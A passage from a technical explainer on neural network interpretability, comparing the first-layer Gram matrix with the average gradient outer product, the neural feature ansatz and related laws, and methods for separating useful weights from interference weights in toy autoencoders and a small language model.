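If ACA is a multiple of the identity, the AGOP is proportional to G. In a network with one output, this requires that no two units are ever active together and that aₖ²Cₖₖ is the same for every unit. The condition is easier to satisfy with several outputs, because the (k, l) entry of the middle matrix is then Cₖₗ times the inner product of the output weight vectors of units k and l. That entry is zero whenever the two vectors are perpendicular, even if the units are often active together.

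The network from earlier sections has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). With independent standard Gaussian inputs, its two weighted sums are independent, and each is positive half the time. If both output weights are 1, C has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ off it. WᵀCW then has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the output's squared slope in feature 1 is on average three times that in feature 2. G does not show this difference, because both of its diagonal entries are 2.

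The AGOP depends only on the function and the distribution of inputs, so rewriting the weights without changing the function can't alter it. When we doubled the first row and halved its output weight, the cosine in G rose from 0 to 0.6, but AW and C stayed the same, so the AGOP did too. Unused and permanently inactive units contribute nothing to it.

But its off-diagonal entries do not reveal interactions. Compare the network with the unrotated version that has one feature per unit:

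| Rows of W | G | AGOP | Do the features interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, 0) and (0, √2) | 2 on the diagonal, 0 off it | 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 off it | no |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 on the diagonal, 0 off it | 1.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal, 0 off it | yes |

The AGOP distinguishes the two networks, which G can't do, but its off-diagonal entries don't measure interactions. Each entry is the average product of the slopes in two features, which doesn't show whether either slope depends on the other feature. In the first network, the features simply add, but the average product is positive because neither slope is ever negative. In the second, f(x) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|), so the slope in feature 1 depends on which feature is larger in magnitude. The average product is still zero, because the slope in feature 2 is 1 as often as −1 when it isn't zero, and the products cancel.

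The AGOP also depends on the data. If both features in the second network are always positive, with the same distribution, the slopes are (2, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. The AGOP then has diagonal entries 2.5 and 0.5 and off-diagonal entries 0.5, although the network's function is the same.

A large diagonal entry can exaggerate how much a feature matters. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2026) give the example cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂, which adds a small, rapid wiggle to a linear function. For n = 10, feature 1 never moves the output more than 0.1 away from x₂. But the slope with respect to x₁ reaches 10, and if x₁ is uniform between −π and π, feature 1's AGOP entry is 50, compared with 1 for feature 2.

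### The neural feature ansatz

The conjecture of Radhakrishnan and colleagues is known as the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). In its general form, it states that after training

G ∝ AGOPˢ

for some power s > 0. Raising a symmetric matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. If the ansatz holds, the input directions that the first layer amplifies most are therefore the ones to which the output is most sensitive. Radhakrishnan and colleagues first stated it with s = 1, and they found a higher correlation in networks whose weights started near zero. Later work often uses s = ½.

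We can derive that exponent for a linear network y = UWx. The slopes are the same at every input, so AGOP = WᵀUᵀUW. Call the network balanced if UᵀU = WWᵀ. Substituting gives

AGOP = WᵀWWᵀW = G²

and G is the square root of the AGOP. This is the minimum-norm relation G² = MᵀM from an earlier section, since MᵀM is the AGOP of a linear network. Balance also survives training if the steps are infinitely small, an idealisation called gradient flow. The loss depends on the weights only through the product UW, and this makes UᵀU and WWᵀ change at exactly the same rate. A network that starts balanced therefore stays balanced.

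Tansley and colleagues extend the result to L layers of weights. Balance now means that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for each pair of neighbouring layers. With three layers, we can remove the layers one at a time, starting from the output:

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³

In general, the AGOP of a balanced network with L layers is Gᴸ, so the ansatz holds with s = 1/L. For the same function, a deeper balanced network therefore has a G whose eigenvalues are closer to equal. If the output's average squared slope is 64 times larger in one eigenvector direction than in another, the ratio of the corresponding eigenvalues of G is 8 with two layers, 4 with three and 2 with six.

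Networks don't usually start balanced. Without weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), gradient flow preserves the initial imbalance. With weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t, and Tansley and colleagues prove that the ansatz then holds in the limit. They checked this with ordinary training steps on networks with 20 inputs, up to several linear layers of 64 units, and a final ReLU layer, comparing G with powers of the AGOP of the linear part. The best power was 1/L at every level of weight decay from balanced starts, and at strong enough weight decay from standard starts. Deeper networks took longer to align.

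For networks with ReLUs in every layer, they tested a weaker consequence. If the target depends on only a few input directions, its AGOP has only a few non-zero eigenvalues, and under the ansatz G should also have only a few. In networks with two to five layers, the singular values of W did fall off in this way, and more clearly with more training data. This supports reading the leading eigenvectors of G as the directions that matter, but it gives little information about individual off-diagonal entries.

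The middle matrix in the formula for the AGOP helps explain the different exponents. For any activation function, AGOP = WᵀMW, where M is now the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the units' weighted sums. The ansatz holds with s = 1 if M is proportional to the identity, and with s = ½ if M is proportional to the unit Gram matrix K = WWᵀ. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) attribute the correlation between G and the AGOP to an alignment of this sort, in which training aligns the left singular vectors of W, which are the eigenvectors of K, with features built from the gradients at the weighted sums. They prove that a related alignment of derivatives occurs almost surely in certain high-dimensional settings.

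A set of forum notes, *A thread into which I'll occasionally post notes on some ML(?) papers*, uses the same factorisation to question what the ansatz explains. W appears on both sides of WᵀW ∝ WᵀMW, so if W is invertible, it cancels and leaves the claim that M is proportional to the identity. The output is then equally sensitive to changes in the weighted sums in every direction, and many different choices of W would be compatible with that. On this reading, the ansatz describes the layers after W and doesn't explain why training picked particular features. The objection is strong for s = 1, but for s = ½, W doesn't cancel completely, because M must match K.

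### Networks that break the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues prove that with some nonlinear architectures, the ansatz can fail even when the network fits the training data as closely as we like. A two-unit network shows why. For f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and standard Gaussian inputs, the AGOP has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ off it. Its eigenvalues, ¾ and ¼, stay unequal when raised to any positive power, so every positive power of the AGOP has non-zero off-diagonal entries. But only one two-unit network computes this function, apart from reordering and rescaling the units, and its G is diagonal, so no choice of s makes the two sides of the ansatz proportional.

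Adding a third unit can make the network satisfy the ansatz without changing its output. If we add the row (1, 1) with an output weight of 0, G has 2 on its diagonal and 1 off it, which is exactly four times the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues use this example to point out that wider networks can often satisfy the ansatz in principle. But training with weight decay would remove the unused unit, so the existence of such a solution doesn't mean that training finds it.

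The simplest version can also fail in trained networks. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) trains ReLU networks on a target that depends on only a few directions, using polar updates, which give each direction of a weight change the same size. The leading eigenvectors of the AGOP lined up well with the target's directions. The space those directions span held 83 to 90 per cent of the AGOP's total eigenvalue, but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weights. If G were proportional to the AGOP, the two percentages would be equal. Taking a square root would make the AGOP's eigenvalues more even and might narrow the gap, but the experiment tested only s = 1. In these networks, G would have made the code look much more spread out than the output's sensitivity was.

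### A law for the end of training

The alternative to the ansatz that the opening section mentioned, *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, with λ > 0. At a critical point, where the derivative with respect to W is zero,

λW + (1/N) Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ = 0

Here N is the number of training examples, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on example t with respect to the units' weighted sums. Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ℓₜ, so

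G = −(1/(Nλ)) Σₜ ∇ℓₜxₜᵀ

The theorem requires that the network is differentiable at the training examples, that the first-layer weights are at a critical point, that the weight decay isn't zero, and that the network uses W only to compute Wx. It makes no other assumption about the activation function or the depth. The formula has no exponent to choose, and it also holds for later layers if we replace xₜ with the layer's input.

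In *FACT*, the later conference version of the paper, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues compared the two laws on ReLU networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using s = ½ for the ansatz. At the end of training, the theorem's right-hand side generally had the higher correlation with WᵀW across the layers. The theorem need not hold earlier in training, and on CIFAR-10 its correlation was low for most of training before rising sharply. The formula holds at bad critical points as well as good ones, so we can't use it to predict which features a network will learn.

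To separate the two laws clearly, the team constructed a task with four features and the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Almost every training example is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). In the rest, about one in 100,000, each feature is chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has squared units and trainable output weights, so it can compute the target exactly.

The target's gradient is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃). At the common point this is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so all four entries in the upper-left block of the AGOP are 0.0004. The target has a nonzero slope in features 3 and 4 only on the rare examples, where the average of x₄² is 5/3 and that of x₃x₄ is 1. Dividing by 100,000 makes the entries for these features tiny.

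Weight decay has a different effect on G. To compute x₃x₄, the network needs two squares, ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)². Making the sum of all squared weights as small as possible gives each of these units a row with a squared length of 0.79. The units for 0.02x₁x₂ need a squared length of only 0.058, however often the features are active. For the network that fits the target exactly with the smallest weights, the two matrices are

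```
              G                         AGOP × 10,000

   0.06   0      0      0             4     4     0     0
   0      0.06   0      0             4     4     0     0
   0      0      0.79   0             0     0     0.17  0.10
   0      0      0      0.79          0     0     0.10  0.17
```

G is large for features 3 and 4 because the function has a large coefficient for them. The AGOP is large for features 1 and 2 because nearly all the data lie where only those features have an effect. If we treat each matrix as a list of 16 numbers, the cosine between the lists is about 0.08. Using the square root of the AGOP raises it to about 0.24, which is still a poor match. G is also diagonal, although both pairs of features interact, because the off-diagonal contributions of each pair of units cancel.

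The trained network behaved much like this. It had ten hidden units and was trained for a million steps, with the weight decay and the frequency of rare examples both set to 0.00001. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* reports a cosine of less than 0.068 between WᵀW and the AGOP, and 0.994 between WᵀW and the theorem's formula. It also proves that for any fixed power s, a suitable choice of the small coefficient, the frequency and the weight decay can bring the cosine for the ansatz as close to zero as we like. The data are deliberately extreme, so the example doesn't suggest that the ansatz usually fails this badly, but it does identify a risk for tasks in which some features rarely matter but are very important when they do.

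The paper also offers a reason why the two laws usually agree, based on kernel machines, which predict by weighing similarities to the training examples. Such a machine can learn features by alternating between fitting the data and updating a feature matrix that plays the role of G. Updates based on the ansatz and on the theorem add up the same terms, one for each pair of training examples, but with different weights. For addition modulo 61, the two sets of weights were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). On 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.1 per cent with the ansatz, 85.2 per cent with the theorem and 83.7 per cent without feature learning. The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct, because the paper compared the terms in kernel machines.

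### Overlap across a whole network

In the toy autoencoder, WᵀW describes how all the features overlap in the network's response. A deep network has no single matrix of this kind. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose using the AGOP of the whole network instead, and call the overlap it measures "gradient superposition".

For the toy autoencoder, the new measure is closely related to the old one. The slopes of output i are the ith row of G when the output is positive, and zero otherwise. Adding up the outputs gives

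AGOP = GDG

where D is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities that each output is positive. If these probabilities all equal q, the AGOP is qG², and the ansatz holds with s = ½. If they differ, the overlaps that pass through frequently active outputs count for more.

Sun and colleagues summarise the AGOP by F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They first trained autoencoders with 1,000 features and two dimensions on 3 to 40,000 examples. As the amount of data grew, the test loss fell, rose to a peak at 500 examples and fell again, a pattern called double descent. F also peaked at 500 examples, and its correlation with the loss over the whole range was 0.98.

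They use linear regression to explain how this could happen. For a linear predictor β·x, F is |β|². Fitting noise along a direction in which the training inputs barely vary requires large coefficients, which raise both the prediction error and F. The autoencoder's data contain no noise, however, so the explanation doesn't directly apply. A low F doesn't prove that the features are good either. At 40,000 examples, always predicting the average training example gave a slightly lower loss than the network (0.9924 against 0.9932), and a constant prediction has an F of zero.

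The team then trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width, at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models of the same size, the correlation between F and test loss was at least 0.95 at 10 million parameters and above, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. Sun and colleagues haven't shown that lower F causes lower loss, and they trained all the models on one body of text.

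F is also a crude measure of entanglement, because it includes the diagonal. Doubling a network's output multiplies F by four without changing how the features overlap. Rotating the input coordinates doesn't change F. The two networks in the table above therefore have the same F, about 1.58, although only one has a diagonal AGOP. To find out which features share a response, we have to look at the AGOP's individual entries.

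### Gradients with respect to the weights

Another approach is to differentiate the output with respect to the weights instead of the inputs. The empirical neural tangent kernel compares two inputs, x and x′, by adding up products of these derivatives over all the network's weights θ:

k(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ)

To first order, it measures how much a small training step that changes the output at x′ would also change the output at x. "Empirical" means that we calculate it from the trained network, whereas the original theory used the network at the start of training. If the network has several outputs, each pair of outputs has its own number.

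The kernel's eigenvectors assign a number to each example in a dataset, so we can compare them with the values of a known feature on the same examples. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues correspond to a network's features. For the toy autoencoder, all the inner products of weights in the kernel are entries of G:

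kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Gᵢⱼ(x·x′) + xⱼ(Gx′)ᵢ + x′ᵢ(Gx)ⱼ + δᵢⱼxᵀGx′

This formula holds when output i is positive at x and output j is positive at x′; otherwise the kernel is zero. Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 if not. G and the biases therefore determine the whole kernel. The kernel adds information about the role the overlaps play for the data.

Lin trained autoencoders with 50 features and 10 or 40 dimensions. The sorted eigenvalues dropped sharply in two places, once between the features that the network could reconstruct and those it couldn't, and again after the 50th eigenvalue. The network has one output per feature, so 50 is also the number of outputs. The leading eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one, both with and without heavy superposition, but only after Lin adjusted how strongly the kernel favoured important features. With the weighting that follows from the loss function,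 only the important features stood out.

Her second test was addition modulo 29, with 512 squared units. The sorted eigenvalues again dropped sharply twice, each time after a group of 56. The first group contained the cosine and sine patterns of the separate operands, a and b. This group was present before training, because the one-hot encoding makes x·x′ zero unless two examples share an operand. It reflects the encoding and the architecture more than anything the network learned.

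The second group appeared at about the 90th pass through the data, just as accuracy on unseen pairs jumped from 0 to 100 per cent. It approximately contained the patterns of a + b and a − b. These are interactions, since cos(2π(a + b)/29) can't be written as a function of a plus a function of b. In the idealised solution to this task, the part of G that links the operands is zero, so the kernel shows structure here that G can miss. The eigenvectors had begun to align with these patterns well before the jump, and only their eigenvalues changed suddenly.

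Lin had to rotate the eigenvectors within each group before she could see the individual patterns. She chose the rotation by looking for patterns that change smoothly between neighbouring numbers, which assumes that we know which inputs are neighbours. The kernel also depends on how the weights are scaled between the two layers. In the network with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the kernel of the input (1, 0) with itself is 4, counting derivatives with respect to W and the output weights. Doubling the first row and halving its output weight raises this to 6.25, although the function and its AGOP stay the same.

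## Does a large entry affect the output?

The AGOP measures how sensitive the output is to each input direction, but it doesn't show which entries of G are responsible. A more direct test is to set one entry to zero and see how the network's errors change. This is simple in the toy autoencoder, whose output is ReLU(Gx + b), because Gᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to output i, so setting it to zero removes only that connection. The test changes G directly instead of W because WᵀW is always symmetric, so no choice of W could remove Gᵢⱼ while keeping Gⱼᵢ.

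### Interference weights

When a layer has more features than dimensions, the weights between features can also interfere with each other. Chris Olah called this "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). In his setup, each of two layers has a feature basis, and there is an ideal weight from every feature in the first layer to every feature in the second. The real network has to fit all these weights into a smaller matrix. The interference between two weights equals the inner product of their source features' vectors times the inner product of their target features' vectors, so both the sources and the targets must overlap. Olah noted that this interference can sometimes help, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful.

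If we now work backwards and calculate the effective weight between each pair of features, some of the numbers will be by-products of the crowding. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and give two definitions. The first compares the observed weight with the one that the pair would ideally have:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

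The second uses the loss:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

A weight counts as useful if ΔL is positive and as interference if ΔL is zero or negative. Olah and colleagues call their results "very preliminary" and ask readers to treat them like early experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

The definitions can conflict. If the autoencoder ignores a feature, the feature's diagonal entry is 0 instead of the ideal 1. The interference is then −1 by the first definition, but removing a weight that is already zero can't change the loss. Likewise, a diagonal entry of 0.8 has an interference of −0.2 by the first definition, although the weight as a whole is clearly useful.

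The distinction matters most to researchers who want to read a network's mechanism from its weights alone, without tracing individual inputs. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Olah and colleagues suspect that people who study a model's alignment could mostly ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

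### Why a large overlap can be harmless

Suppose features 1 and 2 are each active 2 per cent of the time, independently, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let G₁₁ be 1 and ignore all other features. The table gives the change in output 1's expected squared error when we remove one entry.

| G₁₂ | Bias on output 1 | Entry removed | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | G₁₁ | 0.0066 |
| −1 | 0 | G₁₂ | −0.00007 |
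| 0.3 | 0 | G₁₂ | −0.0006 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | G₁₂ | 0.00002 |

The first two rows describe an antipodal pair. Both entries have a magnitude of 1, but the benefit from the diagonal entry is about a hundred times the harm from the overlap. The overlap affects the output only on the one input in 2,500 where both features are active.

An overlap of 0.3 does nine times as much harm as the overlap of −1, because a positive overlap leaks whenever its source feature is active, which happens here on one input in 50. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also treats positive inner products as the harmful ones.

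In the last row, the bias removes the leak whenever feature 2 is active alone. When both features are active, the bias makes output 1 too low and the leak partly corrects this, so removing the overlap slightly raises the loss. The entry is therefore useful by the second definition, but it is interference by the first because the ideal weight is still zero. Olah and colleagues avoid cases with such a small benefit by counting a weight as real only if ΔL is above 0.0001.

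All the effects of G₁₂ shrink in proportion as feature 2 becomes rarer. To judge an overlap, we therefore need information that G doesn't contain, namely how often the source feature is active, how often the target is active at the same time, and whether the bias cancels the remaining effect.

The bias probably also explains why interference weights stay below a ceiling when data is very sparse. Olah and colleagues found this ceiling, but no clean geometric pattern, when they fully trained autoencoders whose features were active only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training strongly penalises overlaps too large for the bias to absorb, but does little to shrink smaller ones.

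Correlations in the data change the pattern again. In another experiment, features were split into two sets of 100, and each input had two active features, both from the same set. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very negative. A negative overlap between features that never occur together may even be useful, because it can cancel a positive leak from the other active feature.

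### Comparing two training runs

The main experiment in the 2025 note uses an autoencoder with 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time, in 20 dimensions. The effective weights are exactly the 10,000 entries of WᵀW. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this more closely matched what they had seen in a language model.

A histogram of the entries, coloured by ΔL, resembles histograms from *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study that extracted features from a one-layer language model and plotted their weights to the possible next words. The resemblance is suggestive, but the toy model's histogram is coloured by the effect on the loss, while the language model's histograms are coloured by how well a word fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature.

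They then trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, and plotted each entry against its counterpart in the first. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other. With full training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

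Comparing two runs doesn't require measuring the loss, and unlike a test against shuffled weights, it gives evidence about individual entries. However, two runs can also agree on interference. While looking for a more realistic model, Olah and colleagues found settings in which both runs reached the same arrangement of features, so the comparison could no longer separate interference from the weights the task requires. Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence that the task doesn't require a weight, but agreement is weaker evidence that it does.

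### When size doesn't separate the weights

In the 100-feature autoencoder, we could mostly separate useful weights from interference weights by ignoring the small ones. This is harder in real models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a feature that responded to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had useful weights and apparent interference weights of similar sizes.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with

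y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a 128 × 128 matrix with eight blocks along its diagonal, and v is −0.1 for every output. Each block covers 16 features. In the version they plotted, a tenth of the entries inside the blocks were non-zero, with values between 0 and 1, and each input feature was active 30 per cent of the time. The network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

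The effective weights are now the entries of U = W_up W_down. On average, only about 205 of its 16,384 entries should ideally be above zero, but U has rank at most 16, so it can't match A exactly. In this network, some useful weights were the same size as some interference weights.

Here G is W_downᵀW_down, which leaves out W_up, so it is no longer the matrix of effective weights. In a replication discussed below, W_down kept its starting values throughout training, and the network learned the task through W_up. G therefore couldn't reflect the eight blocks in the task.

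Olah and colleagues had to search for a model in which useful and interfering weights overlapped in size and two runs differed without making completely different choices about which weights to represent. The block structure helped, but they could not keep all these properties when they trained to convergence. The model shows that size can fail to separate useful weights from interfering ones, but not how often this happens.

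Measuring ΔL for every weight is too slow in a large model, since a million features have a trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four cheaper scores:

- the size of the weight
- expected attribution, which is the weight times the source feature's activity, averaged over all inputs and counting only those on which the target is active
- target-weighted attribution, which gives more influence to inputs on which the target is strongly active
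- frequency, meaning how often source and target are active together

For the antipodal pair in the table above, expected attribution is 0.0099 for G₁₁ and −0.00007 for G₁₂. Expected attribution separates these two weights of equal size because it accounts for co-occurrence.

The first evaluation of the scores used precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights selected. Recall counts a barely useful weight the same as an essential one, so a later evaluation replaced it with the sum of ΔL over the selected weights. The results then looked much more promising. The scores that take little compute miss some useful weights, but those weights tend to matter less.

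### A one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a small transformer, the usual architecture for language models. The network has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on English text and computer code. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each of 4,096 possible next tokens a score.

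The parts of the model pass information through a list of 256 numbers. The direct weight from a current token to a possible next token is the inner product of the first token's input vector and the second token's output vector. It resembles an entry of G, except that the two vectors come from different matrices. Other effective weights are products of more matrices, and some involve features that a separate network extracted from the model's hidden layer. The 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million effective weights. The study therefore tests whether interference weights exist beyond toy networks, but it does not test the first-layer Gram matrix itself.

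Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. If a weight w connects a source with activity s to a token with probability q, its effectiveness is

½w² E[s²q(1 − q)]

where E is the average over the text. A large weight has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Helpfulness is ΔL again, the average rise in loss when we remove the weight. For the same kind of weight it equals

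E[log(1 − q(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c]

where c is 1 if the target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose sw is 2. If the target is wrong and has a probability of 0.001, the weight raises the loss by about 0.0009 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the target is correct and has a probability of 0.3, the weight lowers the loss by 1.7 nats. A large weight towards an implausible token can remain after training because it raises the loss so little.

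The clearest case comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points instead to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

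This is strong evidence that a large weight in a trained language model can be interference. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so the evidence doesn't depend on how well anyone has extracted hidden features.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. High effectiveness was a better indicator than size that a weight was helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful weights, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Within each type of weight, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times that of any harmful one.

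Large weights were sometimes informative. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights were for the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changed the list. The result was less clear for a feature for word endings in French and other European languages. Its largest weights were for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down, but some harmful weights remained near the top.

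A third feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. These weights were misleading because position also affected the feature through attention (the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens), and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant input. The most effective weights were mostly negative ones that stopped the feature from responding to other kinds of white space. A test that removed only one of the two routes would overstate the role of position, because the other route's contribution would no longer be cancelled.

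Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in test loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The trained model's test loss was 3.38 nats, so removing 70 per cent of the effective weights hardly affected performance. Removing weights by size gave much worse results at every stage. But keeping even 15 per cent of the 331 million effective weights leaves about 50 million, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 1 per cent, which is close to the original number, made performance significantly worse.

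Better scoring is unlikely to shrink the list much further without some loss of performance. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the benefit, but warn that adding up single-weight effects may not predict what happens when many weights are removed at once. They think tokens and extracted features may be the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections in another basis.

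Co-occurrence also matters in larger models. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many effective weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. However, whether a connection counts as helpful or harmful depends on the training text. A connection that never affects the output on ordinary text could still affect it on an input designed to exploit that connection.

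### Splitting the parameters into components

Another approach is to find which parts of W the network needs for each input, which avoids the long list of feature-to-feature weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the outer product of two vectors. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece.

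The method learns the pieces and the rule for using them at the same time. For every input, a small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original matrix and to keep the output the same despite the random shrinking. It also penalises high importance, so a piece keeps a high importance only on inputs where it is needed to preserve the output.

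Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on toy autoencoders with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. The right answer is one piece per column of W, because column i multiplies only feature i and so contributes nothing when that feature is zero. The method found these pieces almost exactly. The cosine between each column and its best match averaged 1.000, and the average ratio of their lengths was 0.993 in the smaller network and 1.010 in the larger. An earlier version of the method had produced pieces about 10 per cent too short. In the smaller network, 15 of the 20 available pieces were negligible after training, leaving one for each of the five features.

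Overlap between columns therefore didn't prevent the method from separating the features. The test was favourable, though, because the features were the input coordinates and the correct pieces were already visible in W. It is more useful for checking the method than for learning about the autoencoder.

A more informative variant places an identity matrix between the two layers. Its output is ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), so the effective weights are the same as before. The method again found one piece per column of W, but it split the identity into only as many pieces as there were hidden dimensions, and nearly all of them were important for every input. It treated the identity as a single mechanism shared by the features. If we multiply the pieces back together to get feature-to-feature weights, the off-diagonal entries of G return. Turner and colleagues likewise note that connections between pieces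 can contain interference in decompositions of larger models.

Whether shared weights are best seen as one mechanism is open to dispute. If a network has to double two features that form an antipodal pair, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Olah and colleagues point out that adding two separate weights of 2 would give 4, so the combination behaves more like a maximum than a sum. In this case, one could call the weight a single component. In their 128-feature model, however, features share weights only partly and need different values, which makes that description less natural.

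A third toy model shows how small overlaps can mislead. The network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 hidden units, and Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 pieces in its input weights, one per function. Its task was to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix E first embedded the 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The x part bypassed the hidden units and was mapped back by Eᵀ, so it reached the output as EᵀEx. EᵀE is a Gram matrix with 1s on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of typically about 0.03.

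*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) shows that these small entries caused the network's apparent success. The network's hidden units had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE corrects the errors from the overlaps. When the researchers set M to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. A network trained with M also fell back to that level as soon as training continued without M. The 100 pieces may still describe the trained weights accurately, but they are not good evidence that the network computes 100 functions with 50 units.

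Random shrinking can also miss rare combinations that would damage the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) added a search for the most damaging combination allowed by the importance values, and applied the new method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They also explain why being able to remove all the supposedly unimportant pieces together isn't enough to show that each is unimportant. If two pieces cancel, removing both may leave the output the same, but removing only one may change it, so Braun et al. count both as important.

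### Learning which weights to keep

Cancellation is also a problem for ΔL. Suppose two features are always active together with equal values, and their effective weights to an unrelated output are 0.3 and −0.3. Removing either weight alone causes an error, so ΔL makes both look useful, even though removing both causes no error.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks weights by the effect of removing many at once. Every weight starts with a score of zero. At each step, the method picks a random number k and uses the scores to set a mask, a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each weight, with the multipliers adding up to k. It then adjusts the scores to lower the masked network's loss. Because k keeps changing, this produces a single ranking that should work for any number of weights, with the best 100 always among the best 200, like the nested dolls in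 the name.

They repeated the experiment with 128 features, 16 dimensions and eight blocks, but this time froze W_down because this reproduced the original behaviour more reliably. They compared their method with the four scores that take little compute and with expected gradients, which estimates a weight's importance from gradients at randomly chosen points between removing the weight and keeping it in full.

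Expected gradients and the new method did far better than the scores that take little compute. Expected gradients was best at finding the non-zero entries of A. When Arora and colleagues used ΔL as the standard instead, both methods came close to a perfect ranking. In the final test, they kept only the top k weights and measured the loss for each k. The version of Matryoshka attribution trained with the Adam optimiser gave the cleanest curve. The loss was lower with some of the interference weights removed than with the full set.

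The final test favours Matryoshka attribution, which trains its scores on almost the same quantity that the test measures. The test also uses a single toy task, so it doesn't show how well the ranking would work on a language model's effective weights. The network itself might not be able to reach the lower loss, because U has a rank of at most 16 and setting some of its entries to zero can raise the rank well above that. The interference weights make this network's output worse, but a network with 16 dimensions may be unable to represent the useful weights without them.
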